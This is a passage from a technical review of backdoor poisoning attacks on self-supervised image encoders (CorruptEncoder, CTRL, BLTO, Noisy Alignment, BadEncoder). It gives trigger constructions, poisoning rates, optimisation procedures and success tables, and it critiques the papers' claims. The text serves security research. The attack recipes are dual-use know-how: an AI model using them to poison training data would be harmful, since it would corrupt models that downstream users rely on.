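For the main comparison, the team pre-trained a ResNet-18 with MoCo v2 on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and poisoned 650 images, or 0.5% of the dataset. The trigger was a square of 40 by 40 random pixels. The downstream tasks were classifying the same 100 classes (set A), 100 other ImageNet classes (set B), cat and dog breeds, and flowers. The table gives success rates for one target class per task, averaged over three runs. CTRL, one of the baselines, uses a faint frequency pattern as its trigger.

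| Downstream task | SSL-Backdoor | CTRL | PoisonedEncoder | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, set A | 5.5% | 28.8% | 76.7% | 96.2% |
| ImageNet, set B | 14.3% | 20.5% | 53.2% | 89.9% |
| Pets | 4.6% | 35.4% | 45.8% | 72.1% |
| Flowers | 1.0% | 18.0% | 44.4% | 89.0% |

With a clean encoder, the rates were between 0% and 1.5%. CorruptEncoder needed three reference objects, while SSL-Backdoor and CTRL used 650 reference images, with duplicates where a dataset had too few. The trigger version of PoisonedEncoder had the same three reference images as CorruptEncoder rather than the 50 in its own study, so the comparison probably understates its performance. It was also erratic, reaching 61% on set B for "Komondor" but only 7% for "Rottweiler", where CorruptEncoder reached 91%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to the repeated backgrounds.

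CorruptEncoder did not need single-object photographs in the pre-training data. Its attack success rate stayed above 93% when MoCo v2 was pre-trained on COCO, whose images usually show several objects, or on SUN397, a scene dataset.

### CorruptEncoder+: keeping the object recognisable

Training on the composites changes the object's features as well as the trigger's. As the two become more alike, the features of the attacker's dog may move away from those of other dogs, and the downstream classifier may no longer classify it as a dog. The trigger would then be linked to an object outside the target class.

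CorruptEncoder+ counteracts this by maximising two similarities at once:

$$\max_{\mathcal{D}_p}\left[\mathrm{sim}(f_o,f_e)+\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(f_o,f_{\text{cls}})\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_p$ is the set of poisoned images, $f_o$ and $f_e$ are the features of the object and the trigger, and $f_{\text{cls}}$ is the centre of the target class in feature space. The attacker can't set $\lambda$ in the victim's training, but can choose how many poisoned images serve each purpose. Support images make up $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the poisoned images. Each one joins a reference image to another photograph of the same class and contains no trigger. With $\lambda=1/4$, 130 of the 650 poisoned images are support images.

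On the pets dataset, this change raised the success rate from 72% to 80% with one extra photograph, 94% with five and 98% with ten. The total number of poisoned images stayed the same. Increasing the number of support images from 130 to 260 made almost no difference, but using 390 lowered the success rate to 88%, presumably because too few images with the trigger remained.

A later comparison by Chen and colleagues, who introduced Noisy Alignment, found the attack much weaker. On ImageNet-100 with about 650 poisoned images, CorruptEncoder+ had a success rate of 55% with MoCo v2, 42% with SimCLR, 26% with SimSiam and 20% with BYOL. In the same test, SSL-Backdoor reached 51% with SimSiam and 70% with BYOL. Zhang and colleagues had called their attack independent of the pre-training method, but they had tried neither SimSiam nor BYOL. Chen and colleagues argue that such composites teach the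 encoder to link the trigger to the object but not to ignore the rest of a triggered image, whose features can outweigh the trigger's.

### When the target class is already in the data

Dai and colleagues retested both attacks on CIFAR-10 with "truck" as the target class, and both failed. They attribute the failures to the 5,000 truck images in the training set. They argue that both attacks need a target class that is absent from the pre-training data, because clean images of that class compete with the trigger.

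The original results don't fit a strict version of this condition. CorruptEncoder reached its highest rate in the main comparison, 96.2%, on set A, whose target class, a breed of mountain dog, was also in the pre-training data. PoisonedEncoder's 96.5% for "airplane" came from an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10, which has as many airplanes as trucks. Nine of STL-10's ten classes also occur in CIFAR-10, and the exception, "monkey", was one of the two hardest classes for the attack without a trigger.

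Clean images of the target class can also help the attacker, because the encoder learns from them what the class looks like, which makes the downstream classifier more likely to recognise the reference images. The balance between this benefit and the competition from clean images could vary by class. The retest used only one target class for these two attacks, so it can't separate the effect of the clean truck images from other causes. A direct test would be to pre-train on the same poisoned data with and without the clean images of the target class.

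Attacks on CLIP show more clearly that a shortage of clean images can hurt the attacker. Zhang and colleagues repeated the patch attack of Carlini and Terzis on 500,000 captioned images, poisoned 0.1% of them and trained a linear classifier on the image features. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time for "street sign" and "ski mask" but almost never for "Rottweiler", "Komondor" and "lorikeet", which few of the captioned images showed. The poisoned captions linked the patch to the word "Rottweiler", but the training data contained too few Rottweilers for the model to link the word to the dog. This may also explain why Carlini and Terzis sometimes found a backdoor that worked on the zero-shot classifier but not on a linear one.

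Half of the poisoned pairs in the CLIP version of CorruptEncoder combine a picture of the target object with a caption that names it, to add the missing association between the two. Success rates for the three rare classes rose to between 57% and 89%.

If clean images of the target class don't block the attacks on image-only encoders, even a class as common in web-scale collections as trucks is at risk. Three reference images could then be enough for an attack, provided the attacker can place enough composites in the collection.

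## CTRL: a faint frequency pattern that survives augmentation

Composite images work best when random cropping separates the object from the trigger. CTRL, which Li and colleagues posted in 2022 and presented at ICCV in 2023, instead uses a weak, regular colour pattern that covers the whole picture, so almost every crop contains part of the trigger. This fits the control experiment on SSL-Backdoor, where the attack almost disappeared once the square could appear in only one of the two views. The attacker adds the pattern to photographs of the target class and changes nothing else.

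### Frequencies and colour channels

Image files usually describe each pixel by its amounts of red, green and blue. A conversion turns these into one brightness value, Y, and two colour values, Cb and Cr. People notice small changes in colour less readily than in brightness, so CTRL alters only Cb and Cr.

The discrete cosine transform rewrites each of these channels, which is a grid of numbers, as a sum of wave patterns ranging from broad (low frequency) to fine (high frequency). Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as a sky that gets paler towards the horizon, and high frequencies describe edges, fine texture and noise. In natural photographs most of the energy is in the low frequencies, as *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) points out. Strengthening one high frequency changes nearly every pixel by a small amount, which is hard to see.

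CTRL takes its trigger from FTrojan, an attack on supervised classifiers that Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*. The attacker divides each colour channel into blocks of $N$ by $N$ pixels and strengthens chosen frequencies. In the usual scaling of the transform, strengthening frequency $k$ in both directions by a magnitude $m$ adds this pattern to a block:

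$$\delta(n_1,n_2)=\frac{2m}{N}\cos\frac{\pi(2n_1+1)k}{2N}\cos\frac{\pi(2n_2+1)k}{2N}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ give the pixel's position. Li and colleagues used blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, frequencies 15 and 31, and a magnitude of 50 in the poisoned images. Each frequency then shifts a colour value by at most $2\times50/32\approx3$ on a scale from 0 to 255. The waves at frequency 15 repeat about every four pixels, so a crop 16 pixels wide still contains almost four of them. A small square in one corner, by contrast, is often missing from a crop altogether.

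Wang and colleagues combined a middle frequency with a high one because higher frequencies are harder to see but can be erased by any filter that smooths the image, while lower ones survive smoothing but can become visible. Li and colleagues left blur out of their augmentations, although it is part of the original SimCLR recipe. In a later retest, CTRL was sensitive to both blur and a switch to MoCo v2.

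Other augmentations also affect the pattern. Enlarging a half-width crop to full size doubles the distance between the waves. Each view also has a 20% chance of being converted to greyscale, which removes the colour channels and almost all of the trigger. Both views therefore keep their colour only $0.8^2=64\%$ of the time.

### The feature-mixing argument

To explain how the pattern becomes tied to the target class, Li and colleagues use a simplified model. Let $x$ be a clean photograph of a truck, $r$ the trigger and $x_*$ the photograph with the trigger added. The model assumes that the encoder $f$ mixes their features in fixed proportions:

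$$f(x_*)=(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha f(r)$$

The mixing weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the strength of the trigger. Let $a$ and $b$ be the features of the truck and the trigger in the first view, and $a'$ and $b'$ their features in the second. The similarity that training tries to increase is then

$$(1-\alpha)^2\,a^\top a'+\alpha^2\,b^\top b'+\alpha(1-\alpha)\left[a^\top b'+b^\top a'\right]$$

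The first term compares the truck in one view with the truck in the other, and the second does the same for the trigger. The two products in square brackets, the cross terms, compare the truck with the trigger. For $\alpha=0.3$, the truck term has a weight of 0.49, the trigger term 0.09 and each cross term 0.21. If truck and trigger each match perfectly across the views but have nothing in common with each other, the total is 0.58. Training can add the remaining 0.42 only by giving the trigger features like those of trucks. Adding the trigger to a picture of a cat would then move the picture's features towards those of trucks.

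This argument has a gap. The two-view losses use cosine similarity, which divides by the vectors' lengths, so the expansion equals the cosine similarity only if the mixed features have length 1. A mixture of two different unit vectors is always shorter than 1. In the example with 0.58, each mixed vector has length $\sqrt{0.58}$, so the cosine similarity is already $0.58/0.58=1$, and training cannot raise it by increasing the cross terms.

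A weaker version still holds, because two crops of a truck rarely match perfectly. Suppose the truck's features in the two views have a similarity of 0.5. If the trigger's features have zero similarity to the truck's, the cosine similarity between the views is $(0.245+0.09)/0.58\approx0.58$. If the trigger's similarity to each view of the truck is also 0.5, it rises to $(0.245+0.09+0.21)/0.79\approx0.69$. Training can therefore still increase the similarity between the views by making the trigger's features more like the truck's, but the gain shrinks as the encoder gets better at matching trucks.

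Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For an image $\tilde{x}$ from another class, with the trigger added, and a clean image $x$ of the target class,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\tilde{x}_*)^\top f(x)\right]\ge\alpha-\frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest amount by which the similarity of two views falls below 1. The proof makes four assumptions: features mix linearly, two views of any image have nearly the same features, the trigger's features are identical in both views, and images of different classes have roughly perpendicular features. Greyscale conversion violates the third. The proof also requires all features to have length 1. That requirement and linear mixing alone force the trigger and the truck to have the same features, so the proof comes close to assuming its conclusion.

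With $\alpha=0.3$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the bound is about 0.26. That doesn't guarantee a successful attack, since the triggered cat picture still takes 70% of its features from the cat. A stronger trigger at test time would raise $\alpha$ and could make the attack succeed.

The measurements are more persuasive than the proof. Li and colleagues took 1,000 triggered test images from CIFAR-10 and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each among augmented clean images. As they strengthened the trigger in both the poisoned and the test images, the share of neighbours from the target class rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack success rate rose and fell in the same way, but at higher trigger strengths. When they used the frequency trigger against a supervised classifier, the success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there. That classifier gave triggered images the target label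 even though they formed a separate group in feature space. A backdoor in a self-supervised encoder evidently depends on overlapping features, and a trigger that is too strong can destroy the overlap.

### Results at 1% poisoning

The main experiments used a ResNet-18 encoder and a small two-layer downstream classifier trained on 50 labelled images per class. The ImageNet-100 images were only 64 by 64 pixels. The trigger had a magnitude of 50 in the poisoned images and 100 in the test images. The table gives attack success rates for CTRL and, for comparison, for SSL-Backdoor's square placed at random positions.

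| Dataset | Method | CTRL | SSL-Backdoor | Clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 85.3% | 33.2% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 61.9% | 46.2% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimSiam | 74.9% | 53.1% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 68.8% | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | BYOL | 42.3% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimSiam | 83.9% | 4.9% | 0.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 20.4% | 10.2% | 1.6% |
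| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 37.9% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimSiam | 39.2% | 5.5% | 1.5% |

Clean accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the clean encoder's throughout. The clean encoders' rates of about 10% on CIFAR-10 are at chance level.

CTRL had the highest success rate in every row, but the margin depends on how the baseline was set up. In the first version of the paper, *Demystifying Self-supervised Trojan Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022), SSL-Backdoor appeared to fail completely, with success rates of 10.5% to 11.2% on CIFAR-10. The published paper gives the same figures for a square fixed in the lower right corner and adds the higher ones for random positions. Placing the square at random reduced CTRL's lead with BYOL on CIFAR-10 from 51 points to 16. Li and colleagues also used a small square, which they describe as 5 by 5 pixels. If they kept that size on ImageNet-100,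 it covered 0.6% of each picture, compared with about 5% in Saha and colleagues' experiments.

A 1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 is 500 images, equal to a tenth of the target class. CIFAR-100 also has 50,000 training images but only 500 per class, so the same rate equals a whole class. This is also true of ImageNet-100. With SimCLR on CIFAR-100, the success rate fell from 69% at 1% poisoning to 59% at 0.5%, 34% at 0.3% and 12% at 0.1%. The 12% rate took only 50 poisoned images and is still well above the 1% for a clean encoder.

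The attack's success depended heavily on which images were poisoned. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 85.3% when the target-class images were chosen at random, 57.1% when they were the ones closest to the centre of the class, and 31.2% when they were chosen to be varied. Li and colleagues suggest that random selection represents a simple class well, but a varied selection should do that at least as well. The ranking of the three methods also changed with the dataset and the pre-training method, so some of the difference may be chance.

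CTRL's success rate varied considerably with the encoder's architecture, although the paper describes the attack as insensitive to it. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the rate was 79.8% with MobileNet-V2, 54.8% with SqueezeNet and 38.3% with ShuffleNet-V2. Fine-tuning the whole encoder instead of only training a classifier lowered the success rate from 86.3% to 71.7%.

The trigger can also cause misclassification when the downstream classes differ from those in pre-training. An encoder pre-trained on poisoned CIFAR-100 with SimCLR gave 55.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 20.5% on triggered ones. When the target was "truck" in CIFAR-10 and the downstream task was CIFAR-100, the classifier tended to assign triggered images to related classes such as "bus", "pickup truck" and "train".

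### Where the 99% comes from

The abstract gives a success rate of at least 99% on CIFAR-10 with at most 1% of the data poisoned, while the main results range from 62% to 85%. The difference comes from the strength of the trigger at test time. The attacker can keep the pattern weak in the training images, where someone might look for it, and strengthen it in the images submitted to the classifier. With SimCLR and a magnitude of 50 in the poisoned images, raising the test magnitude from 50 to 250 increased the success rate from 36% to 99%. The default test magnitude is 100.

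The 36% is itself uncertain, because another experiment in the paper gives 67.3% for what seems to be the same setting.

At a magnitude of 250, each frequency shifts colour values by up to 16 instead of 3. Wang and colleagues found their frequency triggers hard to see at magnitudes up to about 100, so the 99% result comes from a trigger two and a half times as strong. "Indistinguishable" therefore describes CTRL's training images better than the test images used for that result. This matters little if the classifier runs unattended, but more if a person reviews the images. Li and colleagues also give only one success rate for each clean encoder, so it is unclear how much a pattern of magnitude 250 would disturb a classifier without any poisoning.

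### Which augmentations the attack needs

The first version includes two experiments that test the explanation more directly than the main results do. One replaced the frequency pattern with a random pattern of the same overall strength across the whole image. The success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to between 10.3% and 10.7%, about the level of a clean encoder, so a faint change across the whole image is not enough for the attack to work. This fits the explanation, because the regular pattern looks similar in different crops, while two crops of a random pattern have little in common.

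In the other experiment, Li and colleagues removed one augmentation at a time. The published paper omits these results. The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Augmentation removed | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% (80.5%) | 61.9% (82.2%) | 74.9% (82.0%) |
| Cropping | 11.6% (55.9%) | 16.3% (34.9%) | 25.9% (10.3%) |
| Mirroring | 53.4% (81.3%) | 47.3% (81.8%) | 50.7% (80.6%) |
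| Colour distortion | 18.3% (74.6%) | 10.4% (77.2%) | 11.9% (74.4%) |
| Greyscale | 99.8% (74.6%) | 26.6% (75.4%) | 12.2% (74.9%) |

The results without cropping are hard to interpret because the encoders were poor. The results without colour distortion are more informative, because the attack almost completely failed while clean accuracy fell by only 5 to 8 points. This may be because an encoder can then match two views by their ordinary colours and relies less on the trigger.

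Removing greyscale conversion helped the attack with SimCLR, where it then succeeded almost every time, but the success rate fell sharply with BYOL and SimSiam. The change should help the attacker with all three methods, since the trigger then keeps its colour in every view. The mixing model cannot explain this difference because it treats all three methods as doing the same thing.

### Does invariance cause the weakness?

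Two-view training makes an encoder's features invariant, meaning that they change little when someone crops or recolours an image. Based on CTRL, Li and colleagues suggest that this invariance protects self-supervised models against adversarial examples, because a slightly altered image keeps its features, but also exposes them to backdoors, because it draws the features of the trigger and the target class together. If they are right, a defender could not easily improve one kind of security without weakening the other. The abstract presents this idea as a finding, qualified by "may", while the discussion introduces it with "we speculate".

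The evidence for the backdoor half of this claim is fairly good. Triggered images do overlap with the target class in feature space, the attack fails when the pattern changes from crop to crop, and it needs strong colour distortion. Saha and colleagues had also found that Jigsaw and RotNet, which don't train by matching views of an image, resisted their square trigger.

The other half is doubtful, because researchers disagree about whether self-supervised models resist adversarial examples better. The first version cites Hendrycks and colleagues (2019) for this benefit, but they added a self-supervised task to supervised training, which is different from pre-training an encoder without labels. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, compared supervised and contrastive self-supervised training directly and found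 that the contrastive models were less resistant. Under a strong standard attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 18.6% with supervised training and from 92.7% to 13.7% with contrastive training, which uses negative examples. They attribute the difference to these negative examples, which push images of the same class apart and leave many of them close to a class boundary.

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) dispute this in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*. They tested seven self-supervised models on ImageNet with a wider range of attacks. The attacks reduced accuracy by 46% of its original value for MoCo v3, 48% for BYOL and 53% for SimCLR, compared with 55% for a supervised model. The self-supervised models' advantage shrank after fine-tuning and largely disappeared in tasks such as object detection. Such a small, task-dependent advantage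 is weak evidence for a general trade-off.

If invariance caused both effects, the methods that best resist adversarial examples should be the easiest to backdoor. BYOL was more robust than SimCLR on ImageNet in both of these studies, but CTRL succeeded less often against BYOL than against SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It succeeded more often against BYOL only on ImageNet-100. The comparison is rough because the encoders were different. Li and colleagues did not measure adversarial robustness on their poisoned encoders. Testing the claim would require varying the strength of the augmentations and measuring both kinds of vulnerability on the same models.

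A failed experiment in the first version also suggests that invariance alone is not enough. Li and colleagues tried optimising the trigger, either in alternation with the encoder's training or against an already trained encoder. The optimised triggers did no better than the hand-chosen pattern, and the success rate fell to 0 late in training. They suspect that the encoder matched the two views by the trigger alone, without connecting it to the target class.

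## BLTO: a trigger learned by simulating the victim's training

In SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, the attacker chooses a trigger by hand and hopes that it survives pre-training. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced BLTO, in which the attacker privately simulates the victim's pre-training and adjusts the trigger until it works in the simulation. BLTO is still a data-only attack, and the poisoned images are photographs of the target class with a faint pattern added. A small network, the generator, computes a different pattern for each image, and the attacker uses the same generator to add the trigger to test images.

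### Why fixed triggers fade

Augmentation can damage a trigger before the encoder learns it. On ImageNet-100 with SimSiam, CTRL's success rate fell from 35.6% to 1.0% when Sun and colleagues added blur to the victim's augmentations.

The other problem is that training spreads the features of different images apart to prevent collapse. Poisoned photographs count as different images even though they share a trigger, and the encoder can separate them by responding less to it.

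Extending the invented calculation for SSL-Backdoor's square shows this. In that calculation, none of the three negatives contained the trigger, and detecting it lowered the loss from about 0.34 to about 0.10. If one negative does contain the trigger, its similarity to the first view is $(0.1+1)/2=0.55$, where 0.1 is the similarity of the two images' ordinary content. The loss is then about 0.36, so the encoder gains nothing by detecting the trigger. The effect is weaker in practice, because at 1% poisoning only about 10 of the 1,022 negatives in a batch of 512 images contain the trigger.

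BYOL and SimSiam don't use negatives, but Sun and colleagues argue that these methods' safeguards against collapse have a similar spreading effect. During SimCLR pre-training on CIFAR-10, they compared the average features of triggered images with those of each class. Neither SSL-Backdoor's square nor CTRL's pattern ever brought triggered images especially close to the target class. Chen and colleagues, who introduced Noisy Alignment, found that CorruptEncoder's success rate on ImageNet-100 reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs and then often declined. They also suspect that the spreading effect is responsible, though the decline could have other causes.

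### The two nested problems

PoisonedEncoder's attacker faced a nested optimisation problem and avoided solving it. In BLTO, the attacker solves an approximate version with a stand-in for the victim's encoder:

$$\max_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;t_1,t_2\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[\mathrm{sim}\left(f_{\theta^*}(t_1(g_\psi(x))),\,f_{\theta^*}(t_2(x_r))\right)\right]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_b}\,\mathcal{L}(x;\theta)$$

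Here $g_\psi$ is the generator with weights $\psi$, and $g_\psi(x)$ is image $x$ with the trigger added. The stand-in encoder $f_\theta$ has weights $\theta$. $D$ is a set of clean images, $x_r$ is a reference image, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are random augmentations from the set $\mathcal{T}$. The poisoned dataset $D_b$ consists of $D$ and the reference images with the trigger added.

The second line is the inner problem, ordinary pre-training of the stand-in on poisoned data with the two-view loss $\mathcal{L}$. The first line is the outer problem. It asks for a generator that gives any image, whatever its class, features similar to those of the target class after augmentation. The attacker alternates between the two:

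1. Add the current trigger to the reference images and mix them with the clean images.
2. Train the stand-in encoder on this mixture for a while.
3. Hold the encoder fixed and adjust the generator so that triggered images resemble reference images more closely in feature space.
4. Return to the first step with the new trigger, occasionally restarting the encoder from random weights so that the search does not settle on a poor solution.

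If blur erases a pattern, or if pre-training has trained the encoder to be insensitive to it, the similarity in the third step is low and training pushes the generator toward a different pattern. Sun and colleagues also think that varying the pattern from image to image helps, because poisoned images then share less for the spreading pressure to act on. Compared with fixed triggers, they measured smaller differences between views of the same poisoned image and less spreading between poisoned images.

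The alternation takes a shortcut. Changing the generator affects the similarity $s$ in two ways:

$$\frac{ds}{d\psi}=\frac{\partial s}{\partial\psi}+\frac{\partial s}{\partial\theta^*}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\psi}$$

The first term describes how a new pattern changes an image's features in the current encoder. The second describes how training on the new pattern would change the encoder itself. The third step uses only the first term because it holds the encoder fixed. An attacker would use the same term to make adversarial examples for a finished encoder. Poisoning affects the calculation only because the stand-in has trained on earlier versions of the trigger. The method therefore has no step that prevents the generator from finding patterns that also fool a clean encoder.

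### Results at 1% poisoning

Sun and colleagues simulated SimSiam training, using a ResNet-18 for the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-34 for ImageNet-100. The trigger could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The target classes were "truck" in CIFAR-10, "apple" in CIFAR-100 and "nautilus" in ImageNet-100. Poisoning 1% of the training images put the trigger on a tenth of the trucks but on essentially every apple and nautilus, so those two classes had essentially no clean images to counter its effect. The downstream classifier gave each test image the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the full, clean training set. The table shows attack success rates.

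| Dataset | Victim's method | BLTO | CTRL | SSL-Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 91.3% | 32.2% | 20.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 94.8% | 23.9% | 17.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimSiam | 84.6% | 34.8% | 12.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 90.4% | 53.5% | 33.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | BYOL | 92.1% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimSiam | 86.2% | 65.0% | 10.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 96.5% | 46.6% | 6.2% |
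| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 99.8% | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimSiam | 98.6% | 35.6% | 13.1% |

Clean accuracy stayed within about one point of an unpoisoned encoder's. Adding blur to the victim's augmentations made CTRL ineffective, but BLTO still had a 99.1% attack success rate on ImageNet-100.

CTRL's inventors had reported 85.3% for their attack with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, but Sun and colleagues measured only 32.2%. They attribute the gap to better pre-training, since their encoders reached about 90% clean accuracy instead of 80%. Better pre-training cannot be the whole explanation, because CTRL did twice as well in their experiments with BYOL on CIFAR-100 as it had in the original study.

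To test whether the simulation was necessary, they left out the inner problem and trained only the generator. The success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 72.0% with SimCLR, 60.1% with BYOL and 17.4% with SimSiam. Without the outer problem, the success rate was about 12% with all three.

### Victims the attacker did not simulate

In the main experiment, the attacker simulated SimSiam, but on CIFAR-10 SimCLR and BYOL were more vulnerable than SimSiam. Success rates also depended on which method the attacker simulated. They ranged from 79% to 91% when the attacker simulated SimCLR, but only from 72% to 76% when the attacker simulated BYOL, even if the victim also used BYOL.

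BLTO also worked on encoders with other architectures. Across eight convolutional networks trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, its success rate stayed between 86.8% and 93.4%, whereas CTRL's varied widely in the CTRL study. A trigger learned with a ResNet-34 on ImageNet-100 had an 82.7% success rate against a vision transformer.

In another test, the attacker learned the trigger on CIFAR-10, but the victim trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The success rate was 99.4% when CIFAR-10 made up only 1% of the mixture. The poisoned images also made up 1%, so there were practically no clean CIFAR-10 images. This result shows that the attack can work when the victim's other images come from a different collection, but it provides little evidence about the effect of competition from clean trucks.

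*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2025) criticises BLTO for relying on downstream data that match the pre-training data. Sun and colleagues had tested an encoder pre-trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 with STL-10 as the downstream task and measured attack success rates of 88% to 96%. They describe the two datasets as having no overlap, although most of their classes, including trucks, are the same. The test therefore addresses the objection for new photographs of familiar classes, but not for unfamiliar classes.

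The victim's batch size and learning rate made little difference, but the temperature in SimCLR's loss apparently made a large one. The attack's success rate fell from 81.9% at a temperature of 0.8 to 26.8% at 0.5 and 12.2% at 0.2. A lower temperature penalises similar negatives more heavily, so this drop fits the spreading argument. But Sun and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.2 in the experiment that tracked BLTO's advantage over the fixed triggers during training. They don't explain the conflict, so BLTO's robustness to this setting remains uncertain.

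### Success without any poisoning

Chen and colleagues raised a more basic objection, which is that BLTO's trigger can work without any poisoning. When they added the trigger to CIFAR-10 images and classified them with encoders trained only on clean data, between 80% and 90% still went to the target class. They conclude that the learned patterns already have strong characteristics of that class, so they subtract the clean encoder's success rate from the poisoned encoder's. The clean rates in the table are calculated from their other two figures.

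| Dataset | Method | Poisoned encoder | Clean encoder | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | 99.1% | 86.0% | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 99.4% | 90.3% | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SimSiam | 99.1% | 81.4% | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 98.7% | 83.1% | 15.6 |
| ImageNet-100 | MoCo v2 | 45.1% | 11.1% | 34.0 |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 77.6% | 30.5% | 47.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | SimSiam | 31.6% | 8.5% | 23.1 |
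| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 51.0% | 17.2% | 33.8 |

If these figures are right, BLTO's trigger works on CIFAR-10 mostly as an adversarial example, not as a backdoor, because it also fools an encoder trained without poisoned images. An attacker could skip the poisoning and still succeed more than 80% of the time, and a defender who removed every poisoned image would be almost as exposed as before.

Sun and colleagues found that distilling a poisoned CIFAR-10 encoder with clean images lowered BLTO's success rate only from 90.3% to 81.1%, and they count this as the attack surviving. But Chen and colleagues measured a similar rate without poisoning, so distillation may have removed the whole backdoor and left only the trigger's adversarial effect.

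The term "backdoor" fits much better on ImageNet-100, where most of the attack's success depends on poisoning. But the total success rate is far lower than the 96% to 99.8% in the original study. Chen and colleagues put the trigger on half of the target class rather than all of it, and used a different classifier and a smaller network. They attribute the lower rate to the augmentations, which is hard to reconcile with the original finding that blur did not weaken BLTO.

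Subtraction has a weakness of its own. When a clean encoder already sends 86.0% of triggered images to the target class, poisoning can add at most 14.0 points, and with MoCo v2 it added 13.1. Dividing the gain by the room available gives

$$\frac{0.991-0.860}{1-0.860}\approx94\%$$

and between 92% and 95% for all four methods on CIFAR-10. Poisoning thus converted nearly all the images that the pattern alone had failed to move. The 9 to 18 points correctly state how much the attacker gains from poisoning, but they don't measure how strongly the poisoned encoder has learned to respond to the trigger. A weaker trigger that hardly affects a clean encoder would measure that better.

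The BLTO paper appeared before the criticism and contains no direct reply. It lists success rates for clean encoders of about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the other two datasets. These rates seem to contradict Chen and colleagues, but Sun and colleagues don't say which trigger, if any, they applied in those tests. The rates match the share of test images that belong to the target class, as one would expect if the images had no trigger.

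A supplementary table on MoCo lists a success rate of 90.9% for a clean encoder. This is probably a copying error, because that number and both SSL-Backdoor figures next to it also appear in the paper's table of batch sizes. If the number were correct, it would confirm the criticism.

The test without the inner problem shows that simulating pre-training produces a better trigger. But a trigger learned against a trained encoder could also be better at fooling clean encoders, so the improvement may not come from the poisoning.

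Some indirect evidence suggests that poisoning contributes more than the subtraction implies. Dai and colleagues measured how much BLTO's CIFAR-10 trigger increased the average similarity between the features of different images. The increase was 0.07 to 0.13 in encoders pre-trained on the poisoned data, but only 0.01 to 0.04 in encoders pre-trained on clean images from other datasets. This measure doesn't show whether the features moved towards those of trucks, and an encoder pre-trained on clean CIFAR-10 might respond more strongly than these clean encoders did. In their retest on CIFAR-10, BLTO succeeded more than 90% of the time with all four methods, but they report no success rate for a clean encoder, so the retest can't show how much of that success came from the poisoning.

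## Noisy Alignment: imitating an attacker who controls training

BLTO's attacker can only simulate the victim's pre-training. An attacker who controls training can write the link between trigger and target class directly into the loss. BadEncoder (Jia et al., 2021) did this, with success rates close to 100%. Noisy Alignment (Chen et al., ICCV 2025) is designed to achieve the same effect with poisoned images alone.

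### BadEncoder: altering a finished encoder

BadEncoder starts with a clean, fully trained encoder $f$ and fine-tunes a copy of it, $f'$. The attacker needs a trigger $e$, one or more reference images $r$, and a set of unlabelled images $x$, called shadow images, which can show anything. Fine-tuning minimises $L_0+\lambda_1L_1+\lambda_2L_2$, where

$$\begin{aligned}L_0&=-\mathbb{E}_{x,r}\left[\mathrm{sim}\left(f'(x\oplus e),f'(r)\right)\right]\\L_1&=-\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\mathrm{sim}\left(f'(r),f(r)\right)\right]\\L_2&=-\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{sim}\left(f'(x),f(x)\right)\right]\end{aligned}$$

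Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and $x\oplus e$ is a shadow image with the trigger on it. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both 1 by default.

$L_0$ falls as the features of triggered images become more like those of the reference images. Fine-tuning could also lower $L_0$ by changing the reference images' features, but the customer's classifier might then stop recognising those images as the target class. $L_1$ prevents this by keeping the reference images' features close to their original values. $L_2$ does the same for ordinary images, which preserves clean accuracy.

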